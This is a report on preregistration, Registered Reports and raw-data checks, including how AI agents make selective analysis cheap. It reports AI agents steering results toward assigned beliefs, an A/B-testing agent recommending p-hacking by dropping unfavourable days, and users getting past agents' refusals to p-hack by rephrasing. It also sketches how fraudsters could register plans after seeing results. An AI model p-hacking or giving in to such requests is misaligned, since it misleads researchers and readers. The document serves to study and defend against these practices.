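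The promise holds only if the authors follow the agreed methods and write an appropriate discussion. They may make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. After collecting the data, they add the results and submit the whole paper for Stage 2, where the reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. The authors may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such. A null result, one that shows no significant effect, is not a reason to reject the paper.

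Preregistration and Registered Reports are easy to confuse, and *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms. But a preregistered plan alone comes with no promise of publication. In a Registered Report, in-principle acceptance means that researchers no longer need a positive result to get published, and the journal can no longer choose papers by their results.

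Researchers still have some motives to report positive findings under Registered Reports. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found that papers with more positive findings attracted more citations, among Registered Reports as well as standard papers. A researcher may also have a theory to defend or a sponsor to please.

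### Positive results in reviewed plans

If Registered Reports reduce selective reporting, they should contain fewer positive results. In a 2021 study of psychology papers, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of standard papers.

Even without a comparison, a literature in which 96% of studies succeed must be leaving something out. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uptake of Preregistration* that studies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so about 20% of them should miss it even if every hypothesis is true.

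The size of the gap is less certain. O'Mahony notes that standard papers may list a supported hypothesis first, and that only three of the journals in Scheel and colleagues' dataset had published both formats. For the thesis, O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard papers from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis. Among papers with hypotheses, the average share with full or partial support was 46% in Registered Reports and 78% in standard papers, a smaller gap than Scheel and colleagues found but still a large one. The people who coded the papers knew which format they were reading, and O'Mahony had not preregistered the comparison.

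Neither study could control which researchers chose Registered Reports or which hypotheses they tested with them. Because in-principle acceptance protects authors from rejection over a null result, researchers may save the format for ideas they doubt. If so, part of the gap reflects riskier hypotheses rather than more honest reporting. Careful researchers, who would have reported their results fairly anyway, may also be more likely to choose the format.

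The same difficulty affects the evidence on quality. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers drawn from 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience. According to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*, the reviewers did not know which format they were reading, and the Registered Reports did as well as or better than the comparison papers on all 19 criteria. O'Mahony judged that hiding the format properly would mean redacting parts of the papers, so some reviewers may have guessed it. The Center for Open Science's *initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational. The Center promotes Registered Reports and employs some of the researchers who ran the study.

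### Positive results in plans that nobody reviewed

The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises four comparisons in psychology, including the one by Scheel and colleagues. The three that found fewer positive results in preregistered work all included Registered Reports. The fourth included only preregistrations filed in a registry, and found that about 68% of results were positive in both preregistered and other studies.

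Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 articles from 19 sports science journals in 2024. Only 10% were preregistered. Among articles that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of the preregistered ones and 56.7% of the others. The difference is small but real in a sample of this size. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of studies that link brain measurements to psychological traits, found at least one significant result in 21 of 26 preregistered studies (81%) and 475 of 489 others (97%).

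Wiseman and Watt think the value of preregistration depends on whether anyone examines the plan. They studied a registry for parapsychology, the search for psychic abilities, whose administrators review each confirmatory plan (one that tests a stated prediction) and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers can't withdraw or hide a plan once the registry has accepted it and testing has begun. The results supported 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in non-preregistered studies from the same journals.

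Parapsychology is an unusually good test case because many scientists doubt that there is any effect to find. If psychic powers do not exist, about 5% of properly run tests should come out positive by chance. Studies with reviewed plans came much closer to that rate than the other studies did, but their 16% is still about three times as high. Wiseman and Watt suggest that some experiments may have had other flaws, such as participants picking up ordinary sensory clues. The registry's records are also incomplete, since eight of its 53 confirmatory studies had not yet reported results and five had been discontinued. Watt helped to set up the registry, so this assessment is not independent.

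### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, and in 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered by the time the first patient enrolled. US and European laws now require registration for many clinical trials.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. However, 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. The researchers who ran those trials might have presented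 them as successes if they had not declared a main outcome in advance.

Large trials of this kind nearly always reach publication, so unpublished studies are an unlikely explanation. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. But all the later trials were in the registry before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials.

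A further problem is that "registered" here means registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as having begun before 2000, some as early as 1991. Registration can't have shaped how those trials began, although it could still have limited what their researchers reported. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not support a causal claim.

Wiseman and Watt describe the other medical evidence as mixed. One comparison found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, while two others found larger effects in unregistered ones. Nobody has settled the matter by randomly assigning researchers to preregister or not. Randomised experiments are rare for any reform of this kind. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of 105 studies, found only five.

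### Vague plans, silent changes and slow reviews

Preregistration can only rule out the choices that the plan mentions. "We will compare the two groups" leaves open which patients to exclude, how to handle missing measurements and which test to use. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite several studies that found that registrations often contain too little detail to deviate from. Sometimes researchers leave a choice out of the plan because they don't realise they have one to make. Maziarz describes a Dutch study whose authors watched medical researchers carry out a preregistered trial and saw them make decisions without considering any alternative.

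Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. According to Wiseman and Watt, about a third of registered clinical trials have a mismatch between the main outcome in the registry and the one in the paper. In the sports science sample, 134 preregistered articles had a hypothesis, and for 93 of them (69%) the registration had no hypothesis or a different one. Maziarz cites a 2023 finding that about half of preregistered psychology studies did not report all their planned hypotheses.

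Some changes to a preregistered plan improve a study. Bennett and colleagues preregistered a comparison of four tiers of journals but found too few articles in the lowest tier, so they merged the bottom two, explained the change and published the original analysis as well. Readers can judge this change because it was disclosed, but they would have to look up the plan to judge an undisclosed one.

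Few people compare a paper with its preregistration. In a 2013 survey of medical journal reviewers, which Cummins and colleagues cite, only 34.3% had looked at any trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The comparison is slow, and it falls to reviewers, who are already in short supply. Cummins and colleagues suspect that even some authors don't know they have deviated from their preregistrations.

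Their tool, RegCheck, does part of this work with AI. The user supplies the registration and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or main outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in each document, and a language model judges whether they agree. RegCheck quotes the passages so the user can check the judgment without searching both documents. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating its accuracy. If tools like this work well, a journal could check every registration it receives, which would remove the easiest way to cheat on a plan. They can't help with vague plans, which contain nothing to compare.

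Because reviewers read the plan twice, Registered Reports reduce several of these problems but don't remove them. O'Mahony found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in Registered Reports than in standard papers, although some researchers publishing standard papers may have written clear hypotheses after seeing the results.

The main drawback of Registered Reports is delay, because researchers can't start collecting data until the journal has accepted the plan. This is a serious obstacle for a doctoral student with three years of funding or an ecologist who has to wait for spring. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* reports that researchers see the format as time-consuming. Some reviewing schemes let authors book a date in advance, so that reviewers are ready when the plan arrives. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* describes trials in which a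 funder and a journal assess the same proposal together, so researchers don't have to apply twice.

### The critics

Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder and that Registered Reports seem better at getting null results published, but argues that even perfect plans won't produce a reliable literature. Results often depend on small decisions about design and analysis, where several options may be equally defensible. Journals also reward findings that differ from earlier ones. In what Maziarz calls "pre-hacking", a team can therefore choose a design that it expects to give a new result, preregister it, follow the plan exactly and publish.

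Maziarz gives the example of older antihistamines, some of which cause a dry mouth, so patients who get a sugar pill may work out that they are not on the drug. A placebo that also causes a dry mouth would make this harder, and could make the drug look less effective. But a company can preregister a trial that uses the sugar pill without breaking any rule. Maziarz also notes that if 20 teams honestly test a useless treatment, about one of them will get a positive result by chance.

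Both points have fairly good replies. Preregistration puts the choice of placebo in a public document, where a specialist can object to it, and reviewers of a Registered Report can object before the trial begins. A registry also lets readers find the other 19 teams. Maziarz doubts that counting them is enough, because teams that use different designs will disagree more than chance alone would explain. This is a strong argument against expecting preregistration to make a whole field consistent. But the psychologist Daniël Lakens, whom Maziarz quotes, defends preregistration for the narrower purpose of letting others judge whether a test could have proved the prediction wrong.

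*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) argues that findings can fail to replicate (hold up when someone repeats the study) even if nobody p-hacks and journals publish everything. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and have a 50% chance of detecting each real effect. They would find about 50 real effects and, at the 5% threshold, about 45 false ones, so nearly half of the significant results would be wrong. Larger studies and better hypotheses would reduce that share, but preregistration would not.

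Another complaint is that preregistration discourages exploration, since a researcher who has committed to a plan may ignore a surprising pattern. But researchers can still explore such a pattern as long as they say which analyses they planned, and a Registered Report can include as many unplanned ones as the authors like.

Registered Reports may not suit some fields. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen found that none of the 20 top-ranked AI journals offered them. AI researchers publish mostly at annual conferences with a single deadline and one round of review, which leaves no room for a second stage. They also compete to be first with a new idea, and could lose the credit while waiting months for permission to start. Much of their work is exploratory, or theory with no experiment to register.

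Gundersen nevertheless ended up in favour of the format. An earlier survey had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, and other researchers had failed to reproduce some prominent results. Gundersen could not build a case against the format for experiments that test a hypothesis, and thought journals should offer it even if conferences can't. The speed of AI research is a good reason to exempt a first report of a new method. It's a weaker reason to exempt a paper whose main claim is that one method beats another, because researchers can easily try many comparisons and report the best.

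### A determined cheat

The problems discussed so far involve selective reporting of real data. Someone who invents data can easily follow a preregistered plan. If the plan specifies 200 patients, an outcome and a test, they can generate a spreadsheet with 200 patients and run the test. Checking the paper against the plan will reveal no deviations, so the invented study will look better than many honest ones. None of the comparisons above measured how often researchers invent data, so they offer no evidence that registration deters it.

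In-principle acceptance has a mixed effect on this kind of fraud. It removes one reason to fabricate, because a disappointing result no longer prevents publication. But a paper mill wants to avoid doing the study at all, so it would find guaranteed publication attractive. It could even invent a null result, which other scientists are less likely to find exciting enough to check.

Stage 1 review does slow the fraud. A specialist may ask why the team chose a particular dose, or ask to see pilot data, and the cheat's answers must still fit the invented results months later. Producing such answers once required expertise, but a chatbot can now draft plausible replies and simulate a small pilot study in minutes, so the delay is probably a bigger deterrent than the questions.

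Ethics approval is harder to invent because another organisation keeps a record of it. Research on patients normally needs an ethics committee's consent before it begins, and a journal that doubts a study can ask the committee whether it approved that project on that date. A forged approval letter fails this check, however convincing it looks. But the committee approves a proposal and does not watch the experiment, so a fraudster with a real university post could get a genuine approval and never recruit anyone. Many studies, such as those on cell cultures or existing public data, may need no approval.

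A public start date limits what a fraudster can plausibly claim. If a team registers a trial in March 2026 and says that it followed each patient for a year, it can't publish the results before spring 2027. This rules out the quickest kind of fraud, in which someone invents a finished trial overnight. A registry entry for a clinical trial also states whether the trial is recruiting and who is eligible, so doctors at the supposed hospital may notice that no such trial is under way. A paper mill willing to wait could still register 50 trials today and sell the papers next year at little extra cost. But the entries would be public, and a search might show one small clinic listed as running more trials than it has patients for.

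This protection disappears when a study claims to analyse records that already exist. The researchers behind the 2020 COVID-19 papers said they had taken their data from hospital databases, so there was no recruitment to notice and no follow-up period to wait for. They could have registered a plan one day and reported results the next, and nobody could have told from the plan whether they had already seen the data, or whether the data existed. To find out, an editor would have had to ask for the records.

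## Preregistration when AI makes analysis cheap

A preregistered plan guards against selective reporting only if the researchers wrote it before they knew the results. In a new drug trial, nobody can know the results until patients have taken the drug. When the data already exist, the main safeguard used to be the effort of analyzing them. A careful analysis of a large survey could take weeks, so few people would try a hundred versions before writing a plan. An AI agent, which uses tools such as code and search to carry out many-step tasks by itself, can now try a hundred in 15 minutes.

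### How false positives add up

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of a nonexistent effect has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If someone runs k independent tests of this kind, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

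1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 64% for 20 tests and 99.4% for 100.

Analyses of one dataset are not independent, because they reuse the same people and often the same measurements. If a researcher excludes three patients and reruns the test, the new p-value will usually be close to the old one. A hundred such variations might carry no more risk of a false positive than ten or twenty independent tests, so the formula usually overstates the risk for a given number of analyses. But in the 2011 simulation, just a few overlapping choices raised the false-positive rate above 60%, and an agent can run thousands of analyses.

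### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four disputed research questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For each question, every agent received the same data and was told to analyse it rigorously. The only difference was a short paragraph that assigned each agent a belief, such as that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare. The instructions did not ask for a particular result.

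Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The experiment used 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions, producing 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. One group tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, and the other that it reduces support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey in an earlier study. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, though the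 gap shrank by more than half.

Because the software logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the disagreement arose. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. When a simple analysis suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, an agent with the matching belief accepted the result. An agent with the opposite belief attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them. Both responses are reasonable for an analyst. The groups' results diverged over later rounds, and the final choice of which model to report widened the gap.

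Chance explains only part of what such a search finds. Models that measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. A researcher who wants a certain answer can therefore pick the definition that favours it, and a bigger survey would not remove the difference.

An AI reviewer using an OpenAI model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics then checked 40 of them, with three people judging each one, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the second figure is rough, and another AI agent had already repaired some faulty statistics before the review. But the reviewers saw the kind of summary that a published paper contains, which gave the outcome, the controls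 and the model and did not reveal the other 99 analyses.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs of four AI models on three datasets. They fixed in advance the quantity that each agent had to estimate, and varied the instructions from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

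That seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' finding that a stated belief is enough. One likely reason for the difference is that their agents had to fit 100 models and pick one, which gave a belief many chances to affect the result, whereas Bertran and colleagues let each agent decide how much to explore.

Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to p-hack and 21% of those that described the hypothesis as implausible. Access to the process therefore exposed some of the selective reporting, but the gap between the groups only narrowed.

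AI agents sometimes refuse to p-hack. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues' summary, slanted wording alone shifted the agents' estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could make the agents inflate them. Users can also get past a refusal by rephrasing the request.

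*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. In some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing readings from days with unfavourable results. Some staff asked it to look for a valid reason to leave out a particular date. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests, and its rule is that launch decisions should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration that staff fixed before the test began. It can enforce this because the sessions run on its own system, whereas a journal has no such access to its authors' computers.

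### The m-value

AI agents can quickly run many reasonable analyses of the same data, so they can also show how unusual a published result is among them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which measures how often a different reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value instead measures how often the same analysis would give such a result on different data under the null hypothesis.

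To calculate it, a reviewer needs a large collection of reasonable analyses of the same data. The reviewer finds the share with results at least as high as the published one and the share with results at least as low, takes the smaller share and doubles it:

m = 2 × min(share at least as high, share at least as low)

If 10 of 1,000 analyses gave a result at least as high as the published one, the smaller share would be 1% and m would be 0.02. Doubling the share accounts for results that are unusually high or unusually low, as in an ordinary two-sided test. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the collection, about 5% of those analyses would have an m-value below 0.05.

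For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used some agents with a belief on either side and some with none. The agents produced about 6,000 analyses at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 passed the AI review. Miao and colleagues then compared the collection with 897 analyses by 42 human teams from the earlier study. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, nearly three times the expected share. This is a share of analyses, so it doesn't mean that 13.5% of the teams did anything wrong. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

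The weak point of an m-value is the collection of analyses it depends on. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica warns against counting how often a result appears across variants of an analysis. The variants aren't random draws from anything, so the resulting percentage has no clear meaning. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on the collection, and reran the exercise with Codex. The two collections gave the same verdict on whether a human analysis fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases. However, both agents may have learned the same conventions from similar training data.

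A small m-value can also have an innocent explanation. A team that knows a survey well may choose an unusual analysis because it is better, and about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. The measure is more useful for deciding which authors to ask about their choices than for accusing them. It also works on studies without a preregistered plan, if the reviewer can get the data.

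*Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a different correction for studies in which an agent did the analysis. The method reruns the agent on many subsamples of the data to estimate how likely it is to pick an analysis because the result looks favourable, then adjusts the reported p-value. An agent's own caution about p-hacking, by contrast, provides no statistical guarantee. However, the reruns have to reproduce the whole selection process. If a person ran the agent 30 times and kept one session, rerunning only that session would miss the most important choice, which was the person's choice of session.

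### Registering after the results are known

Preregistration is supposed to make such corrections unnecessary, but a registration date doesn't prove that nobody had already run the analysis. Suppose a researcher downloads a public health survey and has an agent test 100 links between diet and disease in one morning, and one is significant. The next day the researcher registers a plan to test that link, waits a month, runs the same code again and submits the paper. The plan is detailed, the date is genuine and the paper follows the plan exactly, so a tool that compares papers with their registrations would find nothing wrong.

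In the glossary of FORRT, an open-science training network, Qinyu Xiao describes registering a study after its results are known as a questionable research practice, or even misconduct, whose only purpose is to gain the credibility of preregistration. This was possible long before AI, but when the analysis took weeks, it used up much of the time the deception was meant to save.

Preregistration is still useful when studies are cheap. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro argues that low cost makes it more necessary, because money and time no longer discourage people from trying many analyses. Vaccaro is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who roughly argued that preregistering experiments on AI models has little benefit when each one costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro is right about honest researchers, who can easily talk themselves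 into the tenth version of an analysis. A plan can stop dishonest researchers only if it was registered before they could have had something the study needs, such as the data.

### Data that nobody has seen

Collecting new data is the simplest solution, because if a team registers its plan before recruiting its first participant, no agent could have analysed the responses before registration. PCI Registered Reports, which organises peer review of Registered Reports separately from journals, gives such studies the highest of its six levels of protection against bias.

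At level 5 the data exist, but the authors can prove they have not had access to them. This usually requires a custodian, such as a hospital or a statistics office, that releases records only on application and can confirm when it did so. At level 4 the authors merely certify that they have had no access. At the lower levels they already have the data and certify that they haven't looked at them (level 3), haven't looked at the key variables (level 2) or haven't run the planned analysis (level 1). The platform publishes the level beside the paper's abstract, and at the lowest two it usually asks for extra safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold. AI agents make the bottom four levels weaker, because the only evidence is the authors' word, and with an agent they can now do what they certify they haven't done in minutes.

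A custodian can vouch only for its own copy of a dataset, and anyone can download the American health survey that Miao and colleagues used for their coffee question. Many mass-produced papers also use open datasets like this one. When a survey comes out in two-year cycles, as this one does, a researcher could register a plan for the next cycle and wait for the data.

An AI analyst's training data may also include the results of a study, even if the researcher has not seen them. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents repeated published findings about one of the datasets from their training instead of analysing the data. A custodian's certificate therefore provides less assurance when an agent's training included earlier papers on the same records.

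### Preregistering for the next model

Neither solution works when an AI model produces the data. Social scientists increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to label texts, for instance to judge whether thousands of food diaries show people eating less after joining a diet programme. The researcher can run the model at any time and reword the instructions until the labels show the desired change. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model that does not exist yet.

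Their protocol begins with a pilot, in which the researcher develops the whole procedure on current models. The researcher then registers the exact instructions, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum score on a standard test, and it has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. The researcher also registers what counts as an invalid answer and how many disqualify a model. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

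Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, the models had to classify 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI, although the reviews almost certainly contained no AI text. In the other, they were given 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on two consecutive days, and had to pick the day with fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and there was no diet programme between the two days.

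Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of wording and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some used neutral wording, while others included a hint that polished prose suggests AI or that people tend to eat less on the second day. The team counted a combination as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model to come out.

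| Task | Successful p-hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

Most of these comparisons were retrospective, so Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had p-hacked the last model released before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

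The p-hacks in this experiment were mild. With 100 diaries, a model would need to choose the second day about 59% of the time for the result to differ significantly from 50% in a conventional test. Only two of the 44 diary p-hacks reached that level, and many of the others may just be noise. About 24% of all usable diary results crossed the 53% threshold, and 27% of the p-hacks worked again on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. The pilot therefore gave a cheat almost no advantage, which is good news for the protocol. But the experiment provides little evidence about a strongly biased instruction that would push any model the same way, and a reviewer would have to spot that by reading the registered wording.

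Thomas and colleagues also considered how a cheat might adapt. Registering the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, still failed at least 60% of the time. Restricting the plan to one company's models lowered the failure rate, but not below 50%, although these comparisons involved few cases. A cheat could also register many plans and report only the one that worked. The registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every registration public, which would at least leave evidence of the unreported plans.

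Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan offers much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be p-hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and someone free to search could try more than 11. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built diary datasets in which the second day really was lower, the next model detected the difference about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days.

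The protocol only covers studies in which the model's own output is the data. It would not have helped with the immigration survey, because a regression on fixed data gives the same answer whichever model writes the code, and a researcher who found a convenient regression last week can register it today. It also does not suit a study of a particular model that is already public, such as an investigation of how a chatbot treated its users last year. Researchers who must keep confidential records on their own computers may not be able to use the next commercial release. The evidence for the protocol so far comes from two tasks with yes-or-no style labels. Thomas and colleagues suggest that automated research systems should make the same commitment before each analysis that relies on a language model.

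### AI agents as experimental subjects

Some studies use AI models as experimental subjects. Researchers have language models play economic games or answer moral dilemmas, either as cheap substitutes for human participants or to learn how the models themselves behave. Vaccaro shows how much the results can depend on design choices, using anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The demonstration combined nine models with different instructions, questions, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers, in 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

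Vaccaro wants researchers to register the exact version of each model and the date of access, since "GPT-4" covers several versions that may behave differently and a company can change a model without changing its name. The plan should contain every instruction word for word, the randomness settings, the length limits and the number of retries. It should also specify how to handle refusals to answer, since dropping them and counting them as answers can lead to different conclusions. If another model scores the responses, the plan should specify that model and its instructions too.

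As with any preregistration, the plan also has to fix the main outcome, the statistical test and what would count as support. Researchers can still adapt the design if they register the conditions for changing it. For example, they could commit to adding 500 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of context if fewer than 20% of the pilot answers are correct. If they plan to test whether a finding holds across several models or wordings, they must list all of them beforehand and report every result, including the failures.

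To discourage registering after the results are known, Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many versions of the instructions they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They must also attest that they have not begun collecting the data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie about this, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier. A study of how language models behave in general could avoid relying on the researchers' word by using the next eligible model to be released, as Thomas and colleagues propose. That isn't possible when the study is about one named model, so readers have to trust the researchers' account of the pilot.

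## Depositing raw data

A registered plan cannot show that anyone carried out the study. To check that, an editor needs the raw data, meaning the records before any cleaning, selection or summary. Researchers can deposit these records in an online archive or send them to the journal with the manuscript, so that others can compare them with the published results. The comparison can expose fabrication and unnoticed errors, but it becomes less reliable if AI can generate fake records too.

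### What researchers deposit

The form of raw data depends on the field. In a clinical trial they are individual patient data, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. For a western blot, a common test in laboratory biology that shows proteins as dark bands on a membrane, they are an image of the whole membrane, including size markers that help readers identify each band. Papers usually print only a narrow strip around the bands of interest. In other studies, the raw data are the files that a scanner, microscope or gene sequencer produces. Researchers can also deposit the code that turned the records into the published numbers, so that a checker can see which patients they excluded and which statistical tests they ran.

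Researchers sometimes disagree about how raw deposited data should be. In *No raw data, no science* (2020), Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, describes a database of mouse behaviour that holds only numbers. Ideally it would also include the video footage behind them, which would be much harder to fake, but that would take more money and storage.

Some authors upload their files to a public repository such as Zenodo or attach them to the paper as supplementary material. Patient records may go to an archive that approves each user. Many authors keep the data themselves and promise to send them on request.

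### Checking a spreadsheet

A clinical trial paper typically describes its patients in about ten numbers, the averages and spreads of five characteristics such as age and height, while the spreadsheet behind it holds thousands. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020 and obtained spreadsheets for 153 of them. The typical spreadsheet covered 89 patients and had about 4,600 cells.

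Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor of the journal, coloured the cells so that repeated values stood out, plotted columns in their original order to find recurring sequences, and recalculated the paper's averages and tests. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, copied blocks became visible only after Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight. By then the journal had published the trial. In another, Carlisle missed a repeated run of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

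Another check uses final digits. Suppose a trial records the weights of 200 patients to the nearest 0.1 kg. The last digit should be close to random, so about 20 weights should end in each digit. If 40 of them end in 7, something is probably wrong, because chance would produce that many of any one digit in fewer than one in 5,000 trials with genuine data. An excess of 0s and 5s would be less suspicious, since a nurse may round to the nearest half kilogram.

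Summary numbers can occasionally show that data are false too. One trial without a spreadsheet reported 32 counts of patients, and all 32 were even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. But Carlisle found false data in only 6 of the 373 trials without spreadsheets (2%), compared with 67 of the 153 with them (44%).

The 44% comes from a selected group of trials, so it is not a general rate of false data. At first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious, and from 2019 the journal routinely requested them from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, Egypt and India. Until March 2019, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 5% of trials and found false data in 4% of all trials. Over the following year, the journal obtained spreadsheets for 65% and Carlisle found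 false data in 29%. A sudden fall in authors' honesty is unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the journal had probably been missing most of the false data.

"False data" in this study also includes impossible values and wrong calculations, which may be honest mistakes. Carlisle judged that 43 of the 73 trials with false data would have deserved retraction if a journal had published them, and called these "zombie" trials. Carlisle acknowledges that another assessor might have set a different threshold.

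Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, returned to 209 of the trials from the last year of this period, of which 35 deserved retraction by the same standard. Editors had patient-level data for all 35, but this result is partly circular, because without the data they would have had little evidence for condemning a trial. Preregistration rates were nearly the same, at 94% for the bad trials and 93% for the rest, so a registry entry did not help the editors tell the two apart.

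### Asking before publication

Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts at *Molecular Brain* between 2017 and 2019. In 41 cases the results looked "too beautiful to be true", with huge effects or very little variation among a handful of samples, and Miyakawa asked for the raw data before sending the paper to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts. Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Nine of these came with partial data or none, and seven had data that did not match their results. Only one of the 41 went to reviewers, and the journal accepted it.

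Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed, but the figures don't show how many. Some authors may have withdrawn because another journal would ask for less. Miyakawa had also asked them to report exact p-values and correct for running multiple tests, which some may have wanted to avoid. Because Miyakawa chose papers that looked suspicious, the result can't be extended to the other 139. One strict journal can do little alone, since 14 of the 40 withdrawn or rejected papers later appeared elsewhere.

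Between June 2023 and February 2024, *Anaesthesia* asked for data on each randomised trial that it sent for review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that research teams supplied patient-level data for 59 of 68 trials (87%). For six trials, the teams reported their own errors after the journal's request but before anyone had examined their files, apparently because the prospect of scrutiny made them check their work. Only 24 teams sent usable code, and some sent documents labelled as code that contained none. Bramley did not check whether the data matched the papers, so the 87% shows how often teams were willing to share data, not whether the data were authentic.

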